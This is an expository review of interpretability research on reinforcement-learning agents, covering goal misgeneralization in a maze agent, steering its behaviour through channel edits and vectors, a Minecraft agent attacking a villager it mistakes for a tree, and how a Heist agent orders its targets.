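The evidence for an effect of straight-line distance is weaker than for the other two distances. Dropping this variable from the regression lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about seven mazes in each test set of roughly 1,050. In a second set of 10,000 runs, including it did not improve some of the regressions. Among 13 networks trained on regions from three by three to 15 by 15, its coefficient was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one, while the other two distances had negative coefficients in all 13. Mini and colleagues are more cautious about this variable, but they suspect it affects the agent's decisions.

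The case against a simple return-maximizer doesn't depend on it, however. The distance from the cheese to the corner has a much larger effect on where the agent goes, even though the cheese is worth the same reward wherever it lies. A single fixed attraction to cheese would not produce that effect either. A single scoring rule that valued cheese less the farther it was from the corner would, but such a rule already combines the cheese and the corner, two things that went with reward in training.

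### Was the corner ever a goal that maximized reward?

Researchers often explain goal misgeneralization by saying that several goals earned full reward in training and the network happened to learn the wrong one. Turner argued in a comment on the first write-up that this explains the one-by-one network, whose cheese was always in the corner square, but not the five-by-five network. A five-by-five agent that walked to the corner and stopped would often have missed the cheese, so "go to the corner" did not maximize training reward. Neither did "go to the top-right region", because the agent would still have had to find the cheese once it got there.

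The goal "go to the cheese" maximized training reward, but the network did not learn to pursue it consistently. Turner concluded that it had learned several goals, some of which would have earned less than full reward on their own. He thought this refuted very confident claims that reinforcement learning selects for goals that maximize training reward. In the view he had in mind, a network's built-in biases matter only for choosing between policies that earn the same reward.

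Another commenter replied, "Does anyone do this?" The commenter argued that if reward took absolute priority, training would nearly always select networks that simply memorized their training data, and nobody predicts that. Cotra's and Carlsmith's arguments for reward-seeking rely on training situations in which pursuing a proxy earns the agent less reward, and do not require such a strict view.

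Turner's argument rules out the corner as the network's only goal. Its wider conclusion is less secure, because the network's behaviour as a whole may have come close to maximizing training reward. An agent that heads for the top right and takes any cheese it comes near would collect the cheese in practically every training maze, and the five-by-five network did find essentially all the cheese in its training region. Even selecting strictly for reward would therefore have done little to favour an agent that always went to the cheese.

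Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a precise version of this. They call a maze "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still lose a substantial amount of the true reward. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If the share of distinguishing mazes is at most ε, training can stop at a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. For example, if 1 maze in 100 has its cheese away from the corner, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, which is within a tolerance of 0.02.

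In the five-by-five case, many mazes penalized simple corner-seeking, so a shortage of such mazes cannot explain it. Hardly any penalized heading for the top right and then taking nearby cheese. The theorem shows only that such an outcome is possible, since it does not model which policies a network learns easily. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy in which an adversary keeps choosing the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best return. Agents trained this way misgeneralized less than agents trained on a fixed mix of mazes, although some still did.

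### Preferences across a hundred maze agents

The regression describes one network in detail and its sister networks briefly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied 108 new maze agents. They trained 12 to reach a single object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and the other 96 to reach one object and then another. Each agent then chose between two objects in 100 episodes for each of 276 pairings. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had encountered.

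These choices were largely consistent, though nothing in training required them to be. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B was the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. If A scores one point higher than B, and B one point higher than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairings correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.73% of the rest.

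The agents preferred objects that shared features with their training targets, and shape generally mattered more than colour. The maze agent that chose the yellow gem over the red line favoured colour instead, so networks of this kind do not always favour the same feature. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked. When the two targets shared a feature, the agent valued the second target's new feature much less than it otherwise would have.

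The two-weight policy introduced earlier shows how this can happen. When an old proxy already leads the agent to the rewarded action, training adds little weight to a new one. If cheese already has a weight of 3, the agent goes toward it with probability 0.953. A rewarded "go" with cheese and corner both present then adds only 0.1 × 10 × 0.047 = 0.047 to the corner's weight, compared with 0.5 for an untrained agent.

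These results favour the proxy account over the view that the agent behaves erratically, and they show that an agent's preferences can depend on the order of its training. They leave open whether a network represents several targets or one graded preference, because a single list of scores can summarize either.

### A villager mistaken for a tree

An agent can also do something unintended because it misidentifies an object. VPT (Video PreTraining) is an agent with 250 million parameters that plays the building game Minecraft. Its developers trained it on 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe. It typically begins an episode by going to the nearest tree and chopping four logs.

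In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys et al. (2024) placed a villager in brown clothes under green leaves and fenced it in with invisible blocks. VPT punched the villager to death in roughly 30% of episodes, which takes about 20 blows. An observer who knew only this might conclude that reinforcement learning had made the agent want to kill villagers.

The researchers' explanation is that VPT mistook the villager for a tree trunk. They compare it to male Australian jewel beetles, which mistake brown beer bottles for females. Several observations support this explanation. When villagers under leaves were free to run away, VPT lost interest in them. In one recording, it punched the villager for a few seconds and then looked up to chop the logs above. When the researchers blocked all attacks that the network gave a probability below 99%, VPT left the villager alone and chopped a real tree, which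 suggests it was less certain about the villager. That trial was preliminary, and the agent later got stuck digging through grass.

Jucys and colleagues call the case goal misgeneralization. It is a doubtful example by the definition used here, since VPT may have been pursuing wood, as in training, and misidentified where the wood was. They also warn that they studied a single trained network, and that a network trained from a different random starting point might behave differently.

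In another trial, researchers gave VPT an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore, which carried 20 times the tree's reward. VPT chose the tree on the first run and the diamond on the second. Two runs are too few to tell whether expected reward influenced the choice.

The maze agent could also neglect distant cheese for a perceptual reason. The network receives the whole maze in every image, but as Mini and colleagues point out, convolutional layers pass information only between neighbouring positions, and nothing combines the whole image until the end of the network. Distant cheese may attract the agent less, or the network may fail to connect that cheese with the agent's position. Both would produce the same choices at a decision square, so telling them apart requires changing what the network registers about the cheese without changing the maze.

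## What the maze agent's cheese-tracking channels do

Mini and colleagues found eleven channels, about halfway through the maze network, whose high values follow the position of the cheese. By changing values in these channels, they could alter the network's information about the cheese without changing the maze, and they could often send the agent to a different part of the maze.

Researchers disagree about what changes when an edit redirects the maze agent. If a person who wants cheese hears that it is in the kitchen and goes there, the news has changed their belief about where the cheese is, but not their desire for it. The edit could likewise change only the agent's record of where the cheese is. That record would still count as a goal representation, because changing it sends the agent to another target. But it would not explain why the agent goes to cheese at all, or why it sometimes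 doesn't.

### Finding the channels

The search for cheese-tracking channels began with the cheese vector, the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the same maze. Peli Grietzer, one of the team, looked through the channels that this difference affected and noticed channel 55. The values on its 16-by-16 grid were typically around 0.6 where the cheese was and around −0.2 elsewhere. He then set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes. Mini and colleagues reported in their first write-up that this reliably but only slightly weakened the agent's attraction to cheese, and that he saw no other effect.

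Grietzer and Turner then inspected all 128 channels in the same layer while moving the cheese around, and by eye they picked out eleven whose high values moved with it. A person can easily spot a bright patch this way but could miss a channel that recorded the cheese's position as a faint pattern spread over many squares, so the list was probably incomplete.

This layer's position in the network limits what its channels can represent. Information spreads gradually through a convolutional network, so at this layer the activations around the cheese still depend mostly on nearby parts of the image. If the agent is on the far side of the maze, information about its position has not yet reached them. A high value in channel 55 can then indicate that cheese is present, but not that the agent has decided to go there, since that decision would depend on where the agent is.

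For the same reason, the peak in channel 55 is unlikely to be an estimate of return. Return depends on the number of steps to the cheese, which the network cannot have computed for distant cheese by this layer. The peak could still mark the location of expected reward rather than the cheese itself.

### Resampling from other mazes

A channel can track the cheese without influencing what the agent does. To test for influence, the team hypothesized that the eleven channels affect the agent's actions only through the cheese position they encode. If so, resampling their activations from another maze, the donor, should not change the agent's actions as long as the cheese is in the same place in both mazes.

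Mini and colleagues tested this in 200 mazes by checking whether resampling changed the most probable action at the decision square. Resampling changed that action in 40% of cases when the donor maze had its cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

Under the strict hypothesis, the second figure should have been zero, so the researchers concluded that the channels also weakly affect behaviour through something other than the cheese's position. The first figure could fall well short of 100% even if the hypothesis were true, because the donor's cheese may lie along the same path out of the decision square as the real cheese. An agent already heading for the corner would also not be expected to change course because the signal now indicates cheese in some other remote place. In the researchers' examples, the agent went to the donor's cheese position if it was near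 the top right and ignored it if it was far away, which is roughly how it treats real cheese.

An earlier version of the test gave weaker results. For each of 30 mazes, the team computed the action probabilities at every free square, resampled the channels, and averaged the changes in probability over all the squares. As a control, they did the same with eleven other channels chosen at random.

| Channels resampled | Average change, cheese in the same place | Average change, donor maze chosen at random |
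|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels, as the team had predicted. But about 70% of the change in those channels appeared even when the cheese did not move. Resampling them from a maze with the same cheese position also disturbed behaviour more than resampling the random channels did, although the hypothesis implied no disturbance. Turner found the numbers somewhat weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were true.

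The team thought they had probably picked channels with unusually large effects of every kind. They compared channel 55 with a randomly selected one, channel 52. Resampling channel 55 changed the action probabilities by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and 0.31% with the cheese elsewhere. For channel 52, both figures were 0.06%. This supports the team's explanation, but it also means channel 55 carries something besides the position of the cheese.

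The average may also hide the changes that matter. Most squares in a maze are in corridors with only one sensible way forward, so a large change in where the agent is heading may alter its probabilities at only a few squares. A reader of the first write-up suggested giving more weight to the squares the agent would often occupy. Counting changed decisions at the decision square has a similar effect, which makes the 40% and 11% more informative about where the agent ends up. However, the comparison with randomly chosen channels comes from the averaged test.

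### Redirecting the agent with one activation

Turner guessed that moving the high value in channel 55 would change where the agent went. The team left the cheese in place and set a single activation in that channel, out of 32,768 in the layer, to +5.5. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The activation's position only approximately matches a location in the maze, because the channel's 16-by-16 grid covers up to 25 by 25 squares. The team had also tuned the strength of the edit by hand on one maze.

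In a variant, the researchers set the whole channel to −0.2 except for a single peak of 5.6 at the target. This redirected the agent about as well, and the real cheese seemed to attract it slightly less. The peak therefore accounts for most of channel 55's influence, and the pattern of negative values around it seems to matter little.

The edit worked much better in some places than in others. In reply to a reader's question, the team roughly guessed, without statistics, that editing about eleven activations could send the agent to the top left of the largest mazes about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

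For a proper measurement, the paper uses the normalized path probability. The measure takes the probability the agent gives to the correct action at each step of the shortest path from the starting square to the target, and computes the geometric mean:

P = (π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the agent takes the correct action aᵢ at square sᵢ. If a path has three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36, and the cube root of that is about 0.71. The product shrinks with every extra step, so researchers take the root to compare near and distant targets.

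For these measurements, the researchers removed the cheese and targeted every open square in turn. On 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647. Editing all eleven channels, each with a value of +1.0, raised the average to 0.695.

These scores reflect the probability of a correct action at each step, not the chance of reaching the target. An agent that took the correct action with probability 0.647 at each of 20 steps would walk straight to the target only about once in 6,000 attempts. At 0.695, it would do so about once in 1,450. The chance of arriving eventually is higher, because the agent can pause or turn back and still get there. Even so, a small difference in the score can mean a large difference over a long path.

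The researchers also found that strengthening the single-channel edit did not make up for leaving the other ten channels unedited. The network apparently stores the cheese's position in several channels and uses them together. This may explain why channel 55 needed a value around nine times its usual peak when edited alone, while +1.0 was enough for each channel when the team edited all eleven, since a lone edit has to outweigh ten channels that indicate no cheese at the target.

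Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit. If cheese affected the network's actions only through the eleven channels, editing them should have worked about as well as moving the cheese. The researchers therefore concluded that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms they had not identified.

The edits made the agent more likely to reach targets at every distance from the path between the starting square and the top-right corner, but its chances still fell as the distance grew. The regression on the agent's ordinary choices found a similar pattern, in which cheese far from the corner attracted it less. If the height of the peak determined how strongly a target attracted the agent, a peak nine times the usual height might have been enough to draw it off the route to the corner. It often wasn't, which suggests that later layers strongly influence whether the agent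 pursues the target that the channels mark.

### Why each steering vector works in only one direction

The cheese vector was the team's first attempt to edit the network. They computed it once per maze, with the agent at its starting square, and then subtracted it at every step. At the starting square, this restores the activations the network would have had without cheese. Everywhere else, the agent's position in the image has changed, so the subtraction is no longer guaranteed to restore them.

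Over 100 mazes, the median probability of moving toward the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of moving toward the top-right corner rose substantially, while the probability of any other action hardly changed. Adding random numbers of similar size to the same activations made the agent's movements somewhat incoherent, so the effect depended on the vector's specific values. The result also supports shard theory's prediction that researchers can weaken one attraction and leave the others in place.

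The team first thought the vector represented a general motivation to seek cheese. The agent ignores cheese in many mazes, so if they were right, adding the vector should have made it seek cheese more often, but adding it had almost no effect.

Grietzer proposed instead that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at one particular place. If so, adding the vector does little because the network has already detected the cheese, and a vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in about the same position. A vector from one maze did work in a second maze that had different walls but the cheese in the same place. Mini and colleagues report that such transfers succeed only when the cheese is within about two squares of its original position.

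They also compared subtracting the vector with removing the cheese from the maze. In two of the mazes they show, the agent behaved the same way in both cases, but in a third it did not. They describe hiding the cheese as an important but incomplete approximation of what the vector does.

Turner later constructed a second vector, for the top-right corner. Grietzer had noticed that the agent went to the top right more readily when it could reach a square closer to the corner of the image. Turner therefore took a maze, opened a path to a higher square at the top right, and subtracted the original maze's activations from the altered maze's. He had given this first attempt a 30% chance of working. In several mazes where the agent normally stopped short of the corner, adding the vector made it go all the way there.

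In one maze, adding the vector at half strength had a minor effect, and adding it at full strength had a strong one. Adding it at five times full strength changed little more, and at 20 times the agent's choices became nonsensical. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

Adding the top-right vector changed the agent's behavior, but subtracting it did almost nothing. The cheese vector showed the reverse pattern, and Turner wrote that he did not know why.

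Grietzer's idea about the cheese vector suggests an explanation for both. Suppose each vector carries the network's response to something in the maze. The team used the cheese vector where cheese was present, so subtracting it removed the response and adding it only repeated a response that was already there. Turner used the top-right vector where the path to a higher corner was absent, so adding it supplied the missing response and subtracting it had nothing to remove. If this is right, adding a cheese signal where there is no cheese should attract the agent. The edits to channel 55 did this, although adding a whole cheese vector to a maze without cheese would be a more direct test.

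Mini and colleagues favour a different explanation for the top-right vector. They suggest that the network tracks how high a priority the corner is, and that adding the vector raises this priority. This fits the finding that adding the full vector has a stronger effect than adding half of it, but it is hard to see why subtracting the vector would then fail to lower the priority.

Turner's attempts to transfer the vector between mazes also suggest that it carries information about places. When he took a top-right vector from a very small maze and added it in a much larger one, the agent navigated competently to the central part of the larger maze. Small mazes sit in the middle of the image, surrounded by solid wall, so the top right of a small maze is near the centre of a large one. A vector that raised the priority of the corner should have sent the agent to the large maze's top-right corner.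 Other transfers worked as he had hoped, including one that led the agent to the second maze's top-right corner.

The cheese vector also works on networks other than the one the team studied most. Before looking at the 14 other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, Turner recorded an 80% probability that the technique would work on at least 7. It worked on all of them except the one trained with cheese only in the top-right square, which never went out of its way for cheese even without the intervention. The evidence was ambiguous for the network trained with cheese in a two-by-two region, which seldom went toward cheese, and the effect was less clean for the one trained on a 14-by-14 region.

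### Channels that indicate a direction

If channels halfway through the network encode the cheese's position, some later part has to turn that position into a move. In July 2023, a participant in ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, looked for the result in the last convolutional layer, just before the network computes its action probabilities.

The participant began with two mazes that differed by a single piece of wall. In one, the way to the cheese led up from the agent's position, and in the other it led right. Rotated copies brought the total to eight mazes. The sum of channel 121's activations was above 35 in the two mazes where the way to the cheese led up and no more than 10.4 in the other six. Channel 73 behaved the same way for routes that led right, and other channels seemed to indicate left, down, or a pair of directions. Unlike the cheese-tracking channels,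 channel 121 had high values only around the agent's position.

The researcher then looked at 25-by-25 mazes with the agent at the decision square and the sum for channel 73 above 30. When the cheese was in the training region, the path to the right led to the cheese in 98% of these mazes. When the cheese was outside that region, the path to the right led to the cheese in 33% and to the top-right corner in 67%. The agent went right 98% of the time in both sets. The rest of the network responded to the channel in the same way in both, but when the cheese was outside the training region, the channel usually pointed to the corner.

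These figures show only that the channels and the agent's moves are correlated. To test whether the channels cause the moves, the researcher placed the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 smaller mazes, where an agent starting at the bottom left rarely needs to go up. Setting channel 121 to zero raised the share of mazes in which the agent found the cheese from 40% to 52%, because the channel had been sending the agent the wrong way.

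No single channel controls the agent's choice. In one maze, the researcher set 16 of the most important channels in this layer to zero, and the agent would still have gone to the cheese, although many of its action probabilities changed. The proposed explanation is that many components each make a particular action more likely, some toward the cheese and some toward the corner, and that the last layers add up these contributions. A reader of the study pointed out that this resembles shard theory.

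Channel 121 signals "go up" rather than a destination, but the signal depends on the route to the corner, which can go up at one junction and right at the next. Earlier layers must therefore have computed that route, or at least its next step. A researcher who had examined only channel 121's layer might have concluded that the agent had no goal.

Much of the agent's choice between cheese and corner must take place between the middle of the network and the last convolutional layer. Halfway through the network, the channels' high values follow the cheese around the maze, including to places where the agent usually ignores it. By the last convolutional layer, channels often indicate the way to the corner instead. The agent therefore probably does not ignore distant cheese simply because it fails to detect it. The later layers might give distant cheese little weight, or they might fail to pass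 information about it as far as the agent's position. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

### The dispute over belief and motivation

Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". In the comments on the first write-up, a reader raised the main objection, asking why the channel did not simply encode the agent's belief about where the cheese was, since that belief is what should change when someone moves the cheese.

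Grietzer replied that several channels encode the position of the cheese, but that each seems to start a computation that encourages pursuit under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 88 had about the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 seemed to have an effect only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. Ulisse Mini had also found signs that later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently. Grietzer compared each channel to a perceptual gate that opens onto its own form of cheese-seeking. If the network had a single representation of the cheese that fed a single cheese-seeking process, we would expect the channels to be interchangeable.

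This is the best evidence for the motivational reading, but it was preliminary. The team said they did not know how to use channel 42 to steer the agent reliably, and did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network used any of these channels. The differences also show more about the processes that receive the information than about the channels themselves. A driver and a pedestrian may have the same belief about where a bridge is but use it differently. Not all trained agents divide the work between specialised channels, either. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which builds on the maze work, reports no such channels in an agent with several targets.

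In a second reply, the team defended the word "motivation". They defined cheese-seeking motivation as roughly the computation in the network that draws the agent to a target area, which follows the cheese when there is any. On this definition, changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is also changes its motivation, because the record of the cheese's position is part of the mechanism that attracts the agent. They added that any motivation must eventually consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation, so someone inspecting one of them will naturally think it only records where the cheese is and wonder where the motivation is.

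The reader agreed that motivation must reduce to such operations, but doubted that editing beliefs would give people "scalable control". A more capable agent makes complicated plans, and there may be no reliable way to work out which false belief would make it do a task such as putting red balls in a blue basket. The reader thought an agent might have other parts, properly called its values, that people could edit to control it more generally. The reader's standard example was a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, though agents trained by reinforcement learning might, the reader allowed, not have one.

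The maze agent is unusually easy to mislead because it has no memory. When it reaches the square that an edit has marked, it finds no cheese, but the edit is still in place at the next step and the network has no record that the cheese was missing. An agent with memory could learn to disregard the signal. The team conceded the point about control, replying that they did not think such redirection would be practical for very advanced AI. They were mainly interested in how training builds motivation.

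The disagreement is partly about words, since the team's definition of motivation includes the belief that the reader wanted to separate from it. It is also partly about whether the network contains a separate state that determines how much cheese matters, wherever the cheese is, which is an empirical question. Changing such a state should make the agent more or less interested in cheese in every maze. But the cheese vector worked only near the place where the team had computed it, and adding it did not increase the agent's interest. Another reader argued that subtracting the vector just stops the agent from seeing the cheese, and proposed a further test. Subtracting the difference from the image would erase the cheese, so subtraction should keep working in successive layers for as long as the network is still interpreting the image. It would stop working at the layer where the agent has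 begun to plan its moves.

Most of the results suggest that the cheese-tracking channels hold something like a belief about where the cheese is. The channels respond to cheese even when the agent ignores it, and they do so at a stage of processing too early for the network to have connected distant cheese with the agent. Subtracting the cheese vector usually has the same effect as hiding the cheese. Even when the channels are strongly edited, the agent still tends to stay on its route to the corner.

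The agent may have no activation that represents its attraction to cheese. Reaching cheese always earned the same reward during training, so the network never needed to track how much cheese was worth in each maze. The attraction could lie in the fixed weights of the later layers, which turn a marked position into moves toward it. The motivation would then consist of the whole mechanism, as the team replied, and editing the channels would change only the information those layers receive, as the reader argued.

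Even on this reading, the experiments count against the no-goal account. Changing one number often sent the agent along a winding path to an empty square. If the network had only learned which move to make in which surroundings, with no internal state for a destination, the edit would not have sent the agent there.

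## How an agent with several targets selects the next one

Eleven of the maze agent's channels tracked the one object it had to find. A master's student at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, studied an agent that has to find four objects in Heist, a video game from the same collection as the maze. That agent's later layers used the same channels for all four objects, whereas each object should have had its own set if goals usually have dedicated channels.

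In Heist, the agent has to steal a gem from behind up to three locks. *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023) explains that the locks are blue, green and red, and that each opens with a key of the same colour. According to *EnvGen* (2024), the agent must open the locks in order and scores only by stealing the gem. The keys earn no score themselves, so they are proxies.

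The student trained a network with five convolutional layers, rather than the maze network's 15, so there would be less to analyse. This small network did not learn to play well from a few hundred fixed levels, so the student used an unlimited supply of random ones. After about 800 million steps of PPO training, it had mastered the game, with an average reward of 9.99.

### Blue key first

To see what the agent would do when it didn't need the keys, the student built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and put one object in each of its four arms. The agent could walk straight to the gem, but about 93% of the time it took the blue key first.

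Fetching the blue key before the gem is a poor choice for an agent that discounts future reward. Suppose the gem gives a reward of 10, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and each object is ten steps from the centre. Going straight to the gem takes ten steps, for a return of 10 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.04. Fetching the key first means walking out, back and out again, which takes thirty steps and lowers the return to about 7.40.

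The agent has learned an order (blue, green, red, gem) and mostly keeps to it when the reason for that order no longer applies. A convolutional network of this kind computes each move from the current image, so it needs something more like a priority rule, under which a visible blue key comes before a green one, and cannot be working through a remembered list.

The result is evidence against the agent working out the quickest route to reward from what it sees. It is weaker evidence against the agent following a learned estimate of return. In ordinary levels the keys come with locks, so taking the blue key always brought the reward closer. An estimate learned from those levels could be higher for the blue key than for the gem, even when the way to the gem is open. Training also never penalized this habit, just as it never penalized the key-collecting agent described earlier for picking up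 keys it would not need.

### The same channels for every object

The student next compared the network's responses to the blue key, the green key, the red key and the gem. The agent started at the base of a T-shaped maze and walked to an object at the end of one arm. At each step, the student recorded the activations for four versions of the image that differed only in which object they showed. The student then averaged each channel over its whole grid.

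The same channels responded to all four objects at different levels, whereas dedicated channels would each have responded to only one. A channel's average responses to the four objects formed roughly parallel lines when plotted over the course of a walk. The correlations between these lines averaged 0.956 in the layer conv3a and 0.931 in a later layer, conv4a.

A correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together and is unaffected by any constant gap between them. If a channel averaged −12, −10 and −8 over three steps with the blue key and −9, −7 and −5 with the green key, the correlation would be 1, even though the series always differ by 3. The student interprets this gap as identifying the object, so that the channel encodes the object by magnitude.

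High correlations are unsurprising in this design because the four images differed in only one object, and the agent's approach to that object changed all four in the same way. The constant gaps are more informative, but averaging over the grid hides whether a gap comes from the object's square or from the whole channel. The comparison also needs repeating across levels, because the colours of Heist's walls and background vary and might also shift a channel's average.

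If the level of activation encodes the target, shifting it should change the target. The student tested this in the cross-shaped maze by adding one constant to every activation in a layer. In conv4a, an offset of +4.8 sent the agent to the green key in 94% of trials, and an offset of −5.8 sent it to the red key in 52%. The agent still navigated competently, but it more often failed to collect anything as the offsets became extreme.

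The offset is the same at every position, so it contains no information about where the green key is, whereas the edits to the maze agent's channel 55 marked a particular place. A uniform offset that makes the agent prefer one object over another therefore comes closer to changing the agent's goal than those edits did. But the objects would have to swap arms between trials to establish this. If the green key stayed in one arm and only its distance from the centre varied, the offset could have pushed the agent towards that arm regardless of which object was there.

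Larger offsets also don't consistently lead the agent to later objects. Activations are strongly negative early in an episode and rise as the agent collects objects, so the student suggests that a positive offset imitates a later stage of the game, when the blue key has gone and the green key is next. Increasing the offset should then lead the agent to the red key, and increasing it further should lead it to the gem. In conv4a, however, the red key required a negative offset, which the student could not explain beyond suggesting some kind of wraparound. In conv2a, an early layer, +0.30 sent the agent to the red key 75% of the time, but +0.40 raised gem collection to only 12.2%. The student concedes that it is hard to predict which value will lead to which object.

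Offsets sent the agent to the gem most often when applied in the earliest layer, up to 50% of the time, compared with 3% in conv4a. The student thinks early edits may bypass the learned order because they take effect before the network has combined its information about the targets.

The network may share channels between objects partly because three of the four are keys that differ in colour. A filter that detects keys would respond to all three, though more strongly to some colours than to others. An agent may not need a separate mechanism for each thing it pursues. Brown and Young predicted their maze agents' preferences among many objects quite accurately from a small number of underlying variables, but their evidence comes from behaviour rather than the networks' activations.

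### Places still to be visited

A channel's average shows that its values change but not where on the grid they change. When the student looked at the full grids over whole episodes, the negative values formed regions along the corridors to places the agent had not yet visited. Each time the agent collected an object, the values in the region around that object jumped to nearly zero. In channel 18 of conv4a, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over one episode.

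The student calls this spatial gating, and tested it by clamping regions, which means holding the activations there at zero while the agent moves. The maze didn't change, and the agent could still walk into clamped regions. In one example, the agent normally went to the blue key. With three arms clamped, including the one that held the blue key, it went to the green key in the fourth. The agent went to an unclamped region in 100% of these tests.

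The student then shuffled the objects among the arms. The agent avoided a clamped arm whichever object was in it, so the edit acts on places rather than objects. If it had removed the agent's interest in blue keys, its effect would have moved with the blue key.

The student removed channels from the edit one at a time, kept only those that mattered, and found that editing just 13 of the layer's 32 channels still repelled the agent every time. Dropping a single channel from that set lowered the success rate by up to 25%.

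In the clamping tests, setting a place's negative values to zero made the agent stay away from it. This suggests that negative values mark places the agent still needs to visit. The student describes them as suppressing later targets until their turn comes, which is hard to reconcile with the tests, because removing the suppression should have made the place more attractive.

Clamping is a form of ablation, so it does not show what these activations represent. Setting a region to zero may erase only the mark, or it may erase everything the layer encodes about that part of the image, including the object. In the second case, the agent would avoid the arm because it no longer detected anything there. Subtracting the cheese vector from the maze network raised the same problem.

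Gating also does not explain how the agent chooses the next target. At the start of an episode, the agent still has several places to visit, and some mechanism must make it go to the blue key's location first. The level of activation might determine this order, but the offsets had irregular effects, so the mechanism remains unclear.

These tests are weaker evidence against the no-goal account than the maze agent's walks to empty squares. Each arm of the cross is one turn from the centre, so an edit needs to change only one decision to redirect the agent. Showing that a gated region represents a destination would require a maze with a winding route to it.

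### What probes read at each layer

The student also trained linear probes on each layer to predict the current target object and the direction the agent should move. Fully connected layers, labelled fc, follow the convolutional layers, and each of their units receives input from the whole grid.

| Probe accuracy for | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
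| Current target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

The student concludes that the network identifies its target in the convolutional layers and works out how to get there in the fully connected ones. Consistent with this, accuracy for the target peaks early and then falls. The pattern for direction is less clear, because accuracy at conv3a is already 63.6%, only 3.7 percentage points below the maximum.

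The 99.3% score may also overstate what the network represents. In ordinary levels, the objects still in the maze determine the target: if the blue key is there, it is next. A probe could therefore score almost perfectly by detecting which objects are present. The rare cases in which the agent goes for something else first would be informative, because a probe that read the agent's own choice would predict that other object.

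The first layer has dedicated detectors, although the probe on the whole layer did no better than chance. Five of the layer's channels identified the blue key with over 90% accuracy, five others the red key, and three the gem. The whole-layer probe could have relied on those channels alone, so its 20.0% accuracy probably reflects a limit of the probe or its training. The claim that Heist objects lack dedicated features therefore applies to the later layers, where the network has combined these signals.

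### Sparse autoencoders on game agents

The later layers might still contain a separate feature for each object, mixed together across channels. A network may track more quantities than it has channels. Each channel then carries parts of several quantities, and *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes how a sparse autoencoder is meant to separate them. It is a second network, trained to rebuild the first network's activations from a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) gives the formula:

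x ≈ f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + b

Here x is a set of activations, each dᵢ is a fixed direction the autoencoder learned, and b is a constant. The strength fᵢ(x) is zero or positive, and training keeps most strengths at zero.

The student trained five autoencoders on each of conv3a and conv4a, each with four times as many features as the layer had channels. When they replaced the original activations with the reconstructed ones, the agent performed at 99.6% of its original level for conv4a and 102% for conv3a, so the reconstructions lost little that mattered to performance.

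The student then set single features to chosen values at one location, in a maze with an object at the end of each path. If the network had a hidden feature for each object, some autoencoder features should have redirected the agent to only one object. Instead, individual features redirected it to different objects depending on the value used, much as the original channels had. Most of the successful edits used values well beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so this is weaker evidence than the clamping tests, which used zero, a value within the normal range.

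If the agent encodes objects by magnitude, we would expect the autoencoders to find no object features. If the blue key produces activations of 2·d and the green key 5·d, one feature with strengths 2 and 5 reconstructs both exactly. A second feature would not improve the reconstruction, and because the autoencoder is trained to use few features, training would not favor learning one. These autoencoders also processed each grid position separately, so none of their features could describe a pattern that extends across the maze, such as the gated regions.

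Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained sparse autoencoders on an agent's activations at individual squares of the board. They found interpretable features, such as one for target squares, but the network's own channels already contained all of them. The autoencoders added little because the channels were already specialised, whereas in Heist a sparse autoencoder revealed no specialisation.

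In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found features for particular objects. Their agent, a small transformer (the kind of network behind language models), sorts shapes into four buckets according to one of two hidden rules. It can learn which rule applies only from whether the game accepts its moves. One feature was active when the agent put circles in bucket 1 at the start of an episode, a guess that was right about half the time. Another was active when it correctly put squares in bucket 2.

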